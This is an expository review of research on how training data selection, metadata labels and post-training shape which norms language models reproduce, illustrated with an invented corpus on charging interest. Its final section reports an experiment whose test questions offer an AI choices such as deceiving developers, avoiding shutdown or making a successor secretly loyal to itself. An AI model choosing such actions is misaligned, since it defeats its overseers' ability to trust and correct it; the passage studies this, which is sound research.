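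They then trained the model on text that was seven-eighths junk. When the junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once, the model stored one twentieth as much information about the people in the useful text, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of the same 1,000 people, it did no harm.

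If the second result extends from facts to norms, millions of texts that treat charging interest as normal would act like repetitive junk. A model can learn what they have in common once and then predict it using little capacity, so the majority norm wouldn't crowd out the ban. The greater danger would come from the huge variety of product listings, server logs and passing remarks that a model can never finish learning. But the analogy has an important gap, because texts that accept interest contradict the ban, whereas the repeated biographies didn't contradict the useful ones.

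Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting the same special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. When each biography appeared 300 times in training, adding the token eliminated the loss. The training data didn't explain what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia article, so that the model can learn which sources are worth learning from without being given that information.

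Others have tried this in realistic pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address in front of it, then removing the addresses for the last part of training so that the model also works without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) puts the reported speed-up at 33 percent. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the labels help mainly by showing which documents come from the same source. This would be useful for conflicting conventions, since the model could use a church archive's label to recognize from the first word that the usual assumptions about loans don't apply.

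But source labels may also make short prompts, such as a one-line question about interest, harder to interpret. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested source labels on artificial documents generated by formal grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden source of a short prompt, presumably because the labels had usually identified the source during training. With longer prompts, they inferred the source about as well as models trained without labels and did better on downstream tasks.

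### When texts contradict one another

The experiment closest to a conflict between conventions uses school mathematics. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random mistakes in some corpora, while in others they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, much like a rival convention.

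When the wrong solutions followed a consistent rule, the models gave correct and wrong solutions nearly equal probability. In the main experiments the correct solutions got between 47 and 49 percent, counting only solutions of equal length, and in models with up to 3 billion parameters they got between 49 and 51 percent. We would expect this from cross-entropy training, since each kind of solution made up half of the text. When the mistakes were random, the correct solution got 59 percent of the probability in a model with 86 million parameters, and all the possible mistakes shared the rest. A model may therefore learn a consistent minority doctrine better than it learns the views in the same amount of text from people who each have their own eccentric view.

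When Krestnikov made the consistent sides unequal, the models ranked the larger side's solution higher in 72 percent of cases with a 60–40 split and in 90 percent with an 80–20 split. These figures count how often the larger side came first, not how much probability it received. A model that reproduced a 60–40 split perfectly would put the larger side first every time, so the figures don't show that the models exaggerated the majority.

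Always choosing the most likely token could sometimes favor a minority norm. In the experiments, models trained with random mistakes wrote correct solutions more often than models trained with a consistent false rule, even at sizes where they gave the correct solution no extra probability. The wrong answers were divided among so many possibilities that the single correct answer could be the most likely. A majority's answers could be split in the same way. Suppose that the 90 percent of texts that accept interest began their answers with twelve equally common words, and the 9 percent that follow Deuteronomy all began with another word. Each of the twelve words would have a probability of 7.5 percent, so the most likely first word would be the one used by Deuteronomy's followers.

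This single-author preprint covers mathematics and mostly tests very small models. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version after running better controls, and one consistent false rule lost some ground to the correct one for unclear reasons. The main result for consistent rules is still useful because it held across several corpora and model sizes. However, the experiments did not test questions of right and wrong conduct, and none of the problems included a cue showing which rule its writer followed.

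### From facts to norms

Birthplaces are unusually hard to learn because they are arbitrary. Knowing where one person was born barely helps a model predict where another was. A convention has more structure. A model that has learned that scholastic writers thought money existed only to be spent can predict their views on many different loans, so the ban on usury might be worth the capacity it uses even if it appears much less often than a birthplace would need to. But the exceptions a particular confessor allowed, or the excuses merchants in one town accepted, are closer to isolated facts. A model might therefore learn a rare convention in outline and fill in the details from more common ones.

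The closest direct evidence about culture concerns food and clothing. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compares how often 110 cultures appear in a model's training data with how many of their foods and clothes the model had memorised. The model had usually memorised more items from cultures mentioned in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorised at least one food for 97 of the cultures, but at least one item of clothing for only 45. The paper suggests that models forget what they have learned unless it reappears soon enough, so they would retain less about rarely mentioned cultures. Being able to name a culture's dishes does not show that a model knows its dining conventions, such as who should be served first.

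Frequency doesn't always help either. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models working in Arabic did worst on some of the most frequent words for Arab foods, names and places, often preferring a Western alternative even when the context was Arab. One likely reason is that very common words tend to have several meanings, so many of their appearances don't refer to the food or place at all. A word's frequency can therefore overstate how much a model could have learned about a practice.

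The best available comparison for norms themselves comes from Eriksson and colleagues, who checked models' estimates against a survey of 90 societies. The models reproduced less than half of the real differences between societies. A model that had only partly learned what a society's name implies would make this error, because its estimates for each society would stay too close to the general average. The models were also somewhat more accurate about more developed societies, which probably supply more of the training text. Both findings fit the experiments on rare facts. But the models were finished assistants whose training data is not public, so what their developers did after pretraining could also be the cause.

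## How training as an assistant narrows the range of answers

Post-training tends to make a model's answers more alike, mostly by changing how often it gives each answer and less by removing answers. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus. Much of post-training instead rewards it for answers that score well, and a model can score well by giving the same answer every time.

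### From example answers to reinforcement learning

Developers usually begin this training with example answers. The model learns from them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, so it picks up how common each view is in the examples. If a hundred examples about loans all treat interest as normal, the model learns to do the same when it answers as an assistant, even if the pretraining corpus contained many sermons against it.

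Training on examples doesn't always narrow the range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model's answers less varied or more varied than they should be, depending on the model and the dataset. If the examples vary as much as real answers do, training on them can bring the model closer to that variety, whether its answers were too uniform or too varied before.

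Next come the ratings. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, which is usually a language model adapted to give each answer a single score, learns to predict their choices. The standard formula turns the scores r of answers a and b into a probability:

P(raters choose a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If one answer scores a point higher than the other, the formula predicts that raters will choose it 73 percent of the time.

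In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The average score would be highest if the model always gave its best-scoring answer, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this compromise:

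π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of answer y to prompt x before and after this step. A larger β means a weaker penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Real training only approximates this result.

In the invented corpus, 90 percent of texts accept interest, 9 percent allow it only on loans to foreigners and 1 percent ban it. If the model starts with these probabilities, answers that accept interest score one point more than the others, and β is 2, the probabilities become 98.5, 1.3 and 0.15 percent. The ban drops from 1 answer in 100 to about 1 in 675. If all three positions scored the same, the probabilities would stay the same. If the ban scored one point more than the others, its probability would rise to about 7 percent. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a rare convention more common or rarer, depending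 on how raters score it.

### Pooling the raters' choices

Developers usually train one reward model on everyone's ratings, without information about who gave each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates what can go wrong, using the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In the example, 80 percent of users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, while the other 20 percent need the grant to afford college.

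Suppose also that seeing the information makes each high-income student 1 unit worse off and each low-income student 10 units better off. Showing it then helps students by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But the ratings record only which answer each student chose, and 80% chose the one without the information. The reward model therefore learns to score the answer with the information lower by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points.

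How much this hurts the minority depends on the penalty in reinforcement learning. If the chatbot initially mentioned the grant in half of its answers, a β of 1 would reduce that to 20 percent, which happens to be the minority's share of users. A β of 5 would reduce it to about 0.1 percent, so the minority would almost never get the answer they need.

With more than two possible answers, pooling can override a majority too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins when paired with each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and randomly chosen pairs. The table applies the rule to two invented groups of raters.

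| Answer about charging interest | Rank for 60% of raters | Rank for 40% of raters | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is acceptable | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| It depends on the loan | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| It is wrong | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

Most raters think "it is acceptable" is the best answer, and it would beat either of the others by 60 to 40. But "it depends on the loan" has the highest Borda count because nobody ranks it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which may not choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head. If raters never saw the answer "it is wrong", "it is acceptable" would win, so the outcome also depends on which answers the developer asks raters to compare. This may help explain why assistants so often hedge, although the example doesn't show that it does.

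The comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write any number of answers, and the model changes as developers collect more ratings. Pooling ratings also does little harm when raters disagree only through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the errors follow the same pattern for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters. They also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another.

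As a remedy, the paper proposes a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. The paper tests this model on ratings of either helpfulness or harmlessness, without telling it which kind each rating was. When the model learned only from the helpfulness ratings, the answers themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in its predicted scores. The figure was 77 percent with only the harmlessness ratings and 53 percent with both together. The method therefore detected a hidden disagreement, but one that came from different instructions to raters rather than from different communities.

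### Raters prefer familiar text

Raters can also make a model's answers more alike even when they all agree. In a 2025 paper on a prompting method called verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues reported that raters tend to choose the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises this finding and notes that a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly would reproduce the same preference, so collecting more ratings would not remove it.

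The formula for reinforcement learning shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an answer's score includes a bonus for familiarity, equal to α times the logarithm of its starting probability. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the new probabilities are

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x)^(1 + αβ) / Z

When αβ is 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results, which has the same effect on the three positions on interest as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. But training changes the model itself, so the effect remains when a user samples at a temperature of 1. A rater with no opinion about moneylending could contribute to this effect by marking down an answer in the style of Aquinas because it reads oddly.

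Verbalized sampling is a prompting method meant to get around this narrowing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The method works only if the model can still describe a range of answers that it no longer gives when asked for a single answer.

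Most of the gain may come from asking for a list, with the probabilities adding little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with asking for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92 percent of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 94 percent when also asked for probabilities. GPT-4o covered 93 percent with the plain list and 87 percent with probabilities.

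Developers can also change the training in ways meant to preserve variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep good but rare answers when selecting training data, or that add a reward for novelty. These methods are based on the idea that the loss of variety depends on how a model is trained, so a developer could avoid some of it.

### Base models and the assistants built from them

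Early evidence that post-training narrows the range of answers came from opinion surveys. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023) as showing that training on human ratings concentrated a model's probability on a few survey answers. The models in the 2023 study are now several generations old.

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* They wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages. The questions didn't specify a place, and the prompt told the model to choose one and answer briefly. Another model identified the countries in each answer, with 98 percent accuracy on a sample of 264.

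They first tested eight assistants in all 24 languages. The assistants often chose a country where the language of the question is official. Command-R did so in 43 percent of its answers and GPT-4o-mini in 78 percent. Excluding those countries, Japan was the most common choice for five assistants and the United States for two, with a tie for Gemini. On average, the assistants named 157 countries in English but only 49 in Hausa and 38 in Amharic. They generally named more countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages (rank correlation 0.84).

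Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with the assistants built from them, in English only, to find out when this pattern appears in training. They counted the countries each model named and scored how evenly it spread its mentions, where 1 is perfectly even. Six of the eight assistants named more countries than their base models did, but seven spread their mentions less evenly. For example, the Mistral-7B base model named 91 countries and the assistant named 160, but evenness fell from 0.81 to 0.63. The paper says that evenness fell in every model, but its figures show a small rise for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.70 to 0.71.

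The OLMo models allow a closer look because their developers also release the version trained only on example answers. The table gives the number of countries each version named, with evenness in brackets.

| Model | Base model | After example answers | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 102 (0.84) | 151 (0.63) | 158 (0.64) |
| OLMo-2-32B | 88 (0.77) | 151 (0.65) | 161 (0.71) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 114 (0.74) | 145 (0.66) | 124 (0.64) |
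| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 114 (0.74) | 121 (0.66) | 127 (0.68) |

Most of the loss of evenness happened during training on example answers, before any training on ratings. Pooling and the preference for familiar text both work through ratings, so they can't directly explain most of the loss. They may have contributed indirectly if developers used existing assistants to write the examples. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest examining the examples themselves.

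Because the assistants named more countries but spread their mentions less evenly, it isn't obvious whether their range grew or shrank overall. One way to combine the two figures is the effective number of countries:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

p is each country's share of the mentions. If 30 countries appeared equally often in a model's output, the effective number would be 30. For the three positions on interest, the effective number is 1.43 with the original probabilities and 1.06 after squaring. If the evenness scores take account of how many countries appeared in each model's output, as such scores usually do, post-training lowered the effective number from about 39 to 30 in the smaller Llama model but raised it from about 29 to 40 in the larger Gemma model. By this measure, the range of countries narrowed in six of the eight models and broadened in both Gemma models.

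These results partly support the argument that a model reflects the majority of its data. Post-training seems to push minority answers below their share of the corpus in most of the models, as that argument requires, but the answers it favours need not be the corpus's most common ones. After post-training, the models' English answers concentrated on Japan as well as the United States, although Japan is hardly the main subject of English writing.

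The comparison is limited because base models and assistants respond differently to the same prompt, and the prompts were unfinished sentences, which suit base models better. Each model also ran on its default settings, which may have affected the variety of its answers. Naming a country is also weak evidence that a model can describe its practices, since an assistant could mention Japan constantly and still give a poor account of how Japanese families settle a debt.

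### Sameness within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that a model repeats itself when asked the same open-ended question many times, and that models from different companies also give similar answers. In its best-known example, the paper reports that when many models are asked for a metaphor about time, their answers fall into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. They sorted the metaphors by what each one compared time to, and also used several statistical methods, none of which supported the claim of two clusters. They also object to the original paper's baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, because answers to the same question naturally have more in common, whoever wrote them. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, so they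 leave open whether the hivemind is real.

They also reject the conclusion that only changes in training can solve the problem, because they found that prompts reliably made answers more varied. Similarly, Russo and colleagues found that models reached minority verdicts when given reasons that supported them. Finding that different companies' models are similar wouldn't show why, because the companies may train on much of the same text as well as on similar example answers and ratings.

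Human writing on the same subject is a better baseline, and Majer and colleagues used it in their study of book reviews. They checked which points the models made and how the points combined within a review. They counted the points in each review, then used the counts to sort the reviews of each book into five groups, which they call perspectives.

The human reviews of a book covered an average of 4.9 of the five perspectives, while the models' reviews covered 1.4 to 2.5. Gemini 2.5 showed the largest contrast, covering 98 percent of the points but only 34 percent of the perspectives when it took on a different persona for each review. A model that behaved this way on moral questions might mention every argument against charging interest across its answers without ever combining them as an opponent would.

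The models' reviews were also much more favourable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average tone of human reviews was 0.03, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4.1 and 0.91 for an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. A lack of reviews in the training data is unlikely to explain this difference, because Majer and colleagues estimate that one of OLMo's training collections contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews. Post-training is a plausible cause, since raters may like a pleasant tone, but the study did not compare base models with assistants. The researchers also chose the number of perspectives, five, and a different number might change the size of the gap.

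### Chatbots and web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of factual claims in the answers of 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025. They asked about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, and worded each request in 200 ways. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated each system's effective number of claims, using a method that ecologists use to count species.

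Even GPT-5, the system with the widest range, scored lower than ordinary web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic had an average effective number of 3,110 claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5. Search was therefore 18.7 percent more diverse than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 16 percent less diverse than search. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reversed the comparison without recalculating the percentage, and described chatbots as 18.7 percent less diverse.

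Newer versions, however, generally made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Gemma 3. All the systems had been through post-training, so assistants can become more varied as developers change how they build them. The effective number of claims was about 400 higher for small models than for large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so tend to repeat the same claims. Giving the models web pages to draw on raised the average from about 940 claims to about 1,600.

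More varied claims don't necessarily represent more communities. For five of the eight countries the researchers checked, the answers had significantly more in common with English Wikipedia than with Wikipedia in the local language, and the reverse was true for none. But the questions were in English. The measure also doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, so a model that invented many different facts would score high. Because the study included no base models, it can't show how much of the gap with search comes from post-training.

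### One long answer or many short ones

A drop in variety between answers might be harmless if each answer covers more. Lake and colleagues make this case in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), arguing that one answer from an assistant may combine what a base model would say over many answers. They sorted answers into those that said yes, those that said no, and those that presented both sides. Suppose a base model answers yes to a question 90 times and no 10 times, while the assistant built from it presents both sides all 100 times. The assistant gives only one kind of answer, but every user sees both positions, whereas a user of the base model would have to ask repeatedly to see both.

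In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, such an assistant has lost distributional pluralism, in which a model gives different answers about as often as a population does, and gained Overton pluralism, in which a single response presents the range of reasonable answers. Tests that allow only a short answer would detect only the loss. Models were told to be brief when answering the questions about countries, and Kerche and colleagues made ChatGPT reply with a single place name.

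Longer answers don't remove the whole gap. Wright and colleagues counted every claim within an answer, so a model was credited for each view it covered, but search results still covered a wider range. When Russo and colleagues let models explain their moral verdicts freely, the models relied on fewer values than people did. Neither study compared assistants with their base models, so the assistants could cover more than the base models did. Even so, someone who reads a one-sentence summary of the ban on usury between two other views learns that the ban exists, but not how a person who believed in it would defend it.

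### What the base model still decides

Both the assistant and the reward model usually begin as language models with leanings of their own, before raters have any influence. Christian and colleagues studied ten open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each one a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. One developer had trained two of these models on the same ratings, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom".

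The researchers tested how general this was using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 27 prompts about the best thing ever, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. The effects were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

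The same difference was present before any reward modelling. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities of both the assistant and base versions of a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. They then trained their own reward models on different base models, using identical settings, two separate sets of ratings and varying amounts of data. They describe the inherited difference as surprisingly durable.

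The base model can therefore affect an assistant in two ways: it supplies the starting probabilities in the formula for reinforcement learning, and it influences the scores that multiply them. If both lean the same way, post-training can strengthen a leaning that no rater asked for. The evidence comes from single-word replies and two families of models, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a full answer about how to treat a debtor. But it limits how much of an assistant's outlook we can attribute to its raters. Christian and colleagues conclude that a developer who picks a base model is choosing values as well as performance.

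## What selecting the data does to a model's values

A base model gets its leanings from its corpus, and developers decide what the corpus contains. They leave out much of what a web crawl collects and train on some texts several times. These decisions can change how common a convention is in the training text, even if the developers aren't thinking about conventions.

A short calculation shows how. Let p(y) be the share of texts that follow convention y before selection. Let w(y) be the average number of times such a text appears in the finished corpus: 0 if the developer removes them all, 1 if each appears once, 3 if each appears three times. The share after selection is

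p_new(y) = p(y) w(y) / Σ p(y′) w(y′)

In the invented texts on moneylending, 1 percent ban interest. Suppose a filter keeps only a tenth of these but half of the others, perhaps because it misclassifies badly scanned theology as gibberish. Texts that ban interest would then make up 0.2 percent of what remains. If the developer then included each of them 20 times, their share would rise to 3.9 percent. A model that reproduced its corpus perfectly would reproduce these altered shares.

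### How developers choose text

Developers start by choosing sources. Many take pages from Common Crawl and add collections they consider better written, such as Wikipedia, books and news. Gururangan, Card and colleagues point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that a fairly narrow group of people wrote these collections. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In an open copy of that dataset, 1 percent of the 311,000 web domains supply 75 percent of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* are the two largest sources. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were men.

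Developers then use software to estimate the language of each page and keep the languages they want. FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, is entirely in English, while its companion FineWeb-2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. A model trained only on FineWeb would learn about Islamic rules on interest from English text alone.

A quality filter scores the remaining pages, and developers discard those with low scores. Some filters use simple rules about features such as length. Others are classifiers that score pages by how closely they resemble a trusted collection.

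Toxicity filters are meant to remove abuse and hate speech. The crudest kind discards every page that contains a word on a blocklist. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that such lists remove a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minority groups. They also cite a study which found that scores from Perspective, a popular toxicity-scoring tool, matched the attitudes of white, conservative, female raters, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic.

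Developers also remove duplicates, but how many they remove depends on where they look. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, so a page that stayed online for years can appear many times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state media in the two FineWeb corpora, of which only 58 million would remain after removing duplicates across all the crawls. Stricter removal can also hide how widely people share a text, since a proverb that thousands of people copied onto their own pages might count only once.

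Finally, developers repeat texts they value or save them for mid-training. They can also have a language model write new texts and add those. (The builders of historical models select by date as well.)

### What a quality filter prefers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description to find out whose writing it favours. The filter is a simple classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl, using only the words and short phrases in each text. Its training included no definition of quality, so a high score means only that a page resembles the trusted collections.

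The researchers ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers, which they matched to census data by location. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a score about one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. These effects add up because wealth, education and city life tend to go together, but the measured factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

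Subject and style made a larger difference. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

The filter's scores also bore little relation to people's judgments of quality. News from unreliable outlets scored as well as news from reliable ones, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

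The result about pronouns may matter more than the one about house prices for how a model represents human practices. People usually describe their own customs in the first person, while encyclopedias describe other people's customs in the third. A filter that gives higher scores to third-person text would favour outsiders' accounts, which could add to the problem that Wang and colleagues found when models answered on behalf of blind people. This is a guess, because Gururangan and colleagues measured the filter's scores but did not train a language model on the filtered text. The filter also dates from 2020, and developers have since adopted others.

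### What the makers of open corpora document

Some makers of recent corpora publish their filtering steps, and they choose text for different reasons. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of DCLM, an open English corpus, adjusted it heavily to raise models' scores on standard tests, which cover things like school knowledge, arithmetic and physical common sense. A text about a minority custom could therefore be left out just because it didn't help raise those scores.

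*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents an open multilingual model, describes an openly political filter. The developers removed Russian state propaganda by excluding web domains that European authorities had restricted and by filtering Russian text on certain topics. They argue that Russian law punishes dissent on these topics, including LGBT rights, so the text online reflects suppression rather than consensus. That is a good reason to doubt that the most common views in Russian text online are the most widely held. But a filter that removed all Russian text on a topic would also remove what exiles and critics wrote about it.

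Because FineWeb is open, Li, Haider and colleagues could measure how much of it comes from state media. They used ratings from the State Media Monitor database to separate editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, from government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT. Together, these outlets never supplied more than about 0.6 percent of the English pages, but they supplied far more in some smaller languages.

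| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Government-controlled outlets account for about one in ten Uyghur pages. Independent public broadcasters account for a similar share of pages in Māori and Nynorsk, so a model could pick up one institution's style and outlook even if no government intended it.

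Publishers can also change the mix by blocking the programs that collect training text. Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. From late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of their earlier number, while pages from controlled outlets changed much less. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute this to publishers blocking the collection programs. The figures depend partly on the ratings, which since 2025 have classed Voice of America and other US government broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent.

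### Scripted news in Chinese training text

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print as news. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines, in six linked studies, whether this material reaches language models and changes what they say. The paper starts with 530,694 newspaper articles based on such scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

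The researchers compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website, but the Wikipedia count leaves out copies of its text on other sites, so the ratio exaggerates how common the state's text is relative to Wikipedia's. When the researchers matched Wikipedia by its wording too, the ratio was 12 to 1.

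Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the name. Only 12 percent of all matched documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were spread across other sites, so blocking official domains would miss most of them. CulturaX's makers had already removed duplicates, but pages that copy only part of an article don't count as duplicates.

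To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-13b on Chinese documents. This Meta model had originally been trained on very little Chinese. They used scripted news for one version, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years for a second, and ordinary pages from CulturaX for a third. They then trained every version on the same English example answers and asked 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a version without the extra pretraining.

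The version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles was judged more favourable almost 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the extra text had no effect. The other two sets of documents also raised the figure, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy, while the version trained on the same number of ordinary pages answered yes.

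The comparison with other state-controlled news is the most useful part of this experiment, since it suggests that the scripts have an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. But the 80 percent figure measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Llama-2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text, and the articles came at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have the most influence. A model trained on a wide range of Chinese writing might change less. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge that they can't tell how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

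The developers of the leading commercial models don't disclose their training data, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of these phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

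The researchers also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell which was which. Nine research assistants found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 53 percent, close to chance. With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. The pattern was the same for questions that real users had asked.

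The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. Models tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably in the national language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction. The result held when the researchers compared the national language with Chinese or Spanish instead of English.

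This last result is a correlation and could have other explanations. People in some of these countries may sincerely think well of their governments, or developers may have done less post-training in those languages. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains them together. The main figures for commercial models come from systems in use in 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the phrase test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study with newer models, and present the results on a companion website.

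Scripted news made up a small share of the Chinese documents, and the government officials who wrote it were a far smaller share of Chinese people. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on one subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the corpus and spoken mainly in one country. Krestnikov's experiments with false rules in mathematics also suggest that consistency helps. So a norm could dominate a model's answers on a subject because one organisation repeated it in the same words, even if most people who wrote about the subject disagreed with it.

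### Texts about how AI systems behave

A corpus also contains novels about murderous computers and articles about the dangers of AI. A model answering as an AI assistant might draw on them to predict what an AI assistant would do. To test this, Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, which made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third and fourth models learned from all the web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. Other language models wrote these in forms such as research papers, news stories and science fiction. The third model's documents showed AI systems behaving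 badly when they faced high-stakes choices, while the fourth's showed them behaving well and explained why they had rejected the alternative.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from books, blog posts and interviews about AI safety. Each question offered two actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI itself. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

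| Text about AI in the corpus | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Synthetic documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

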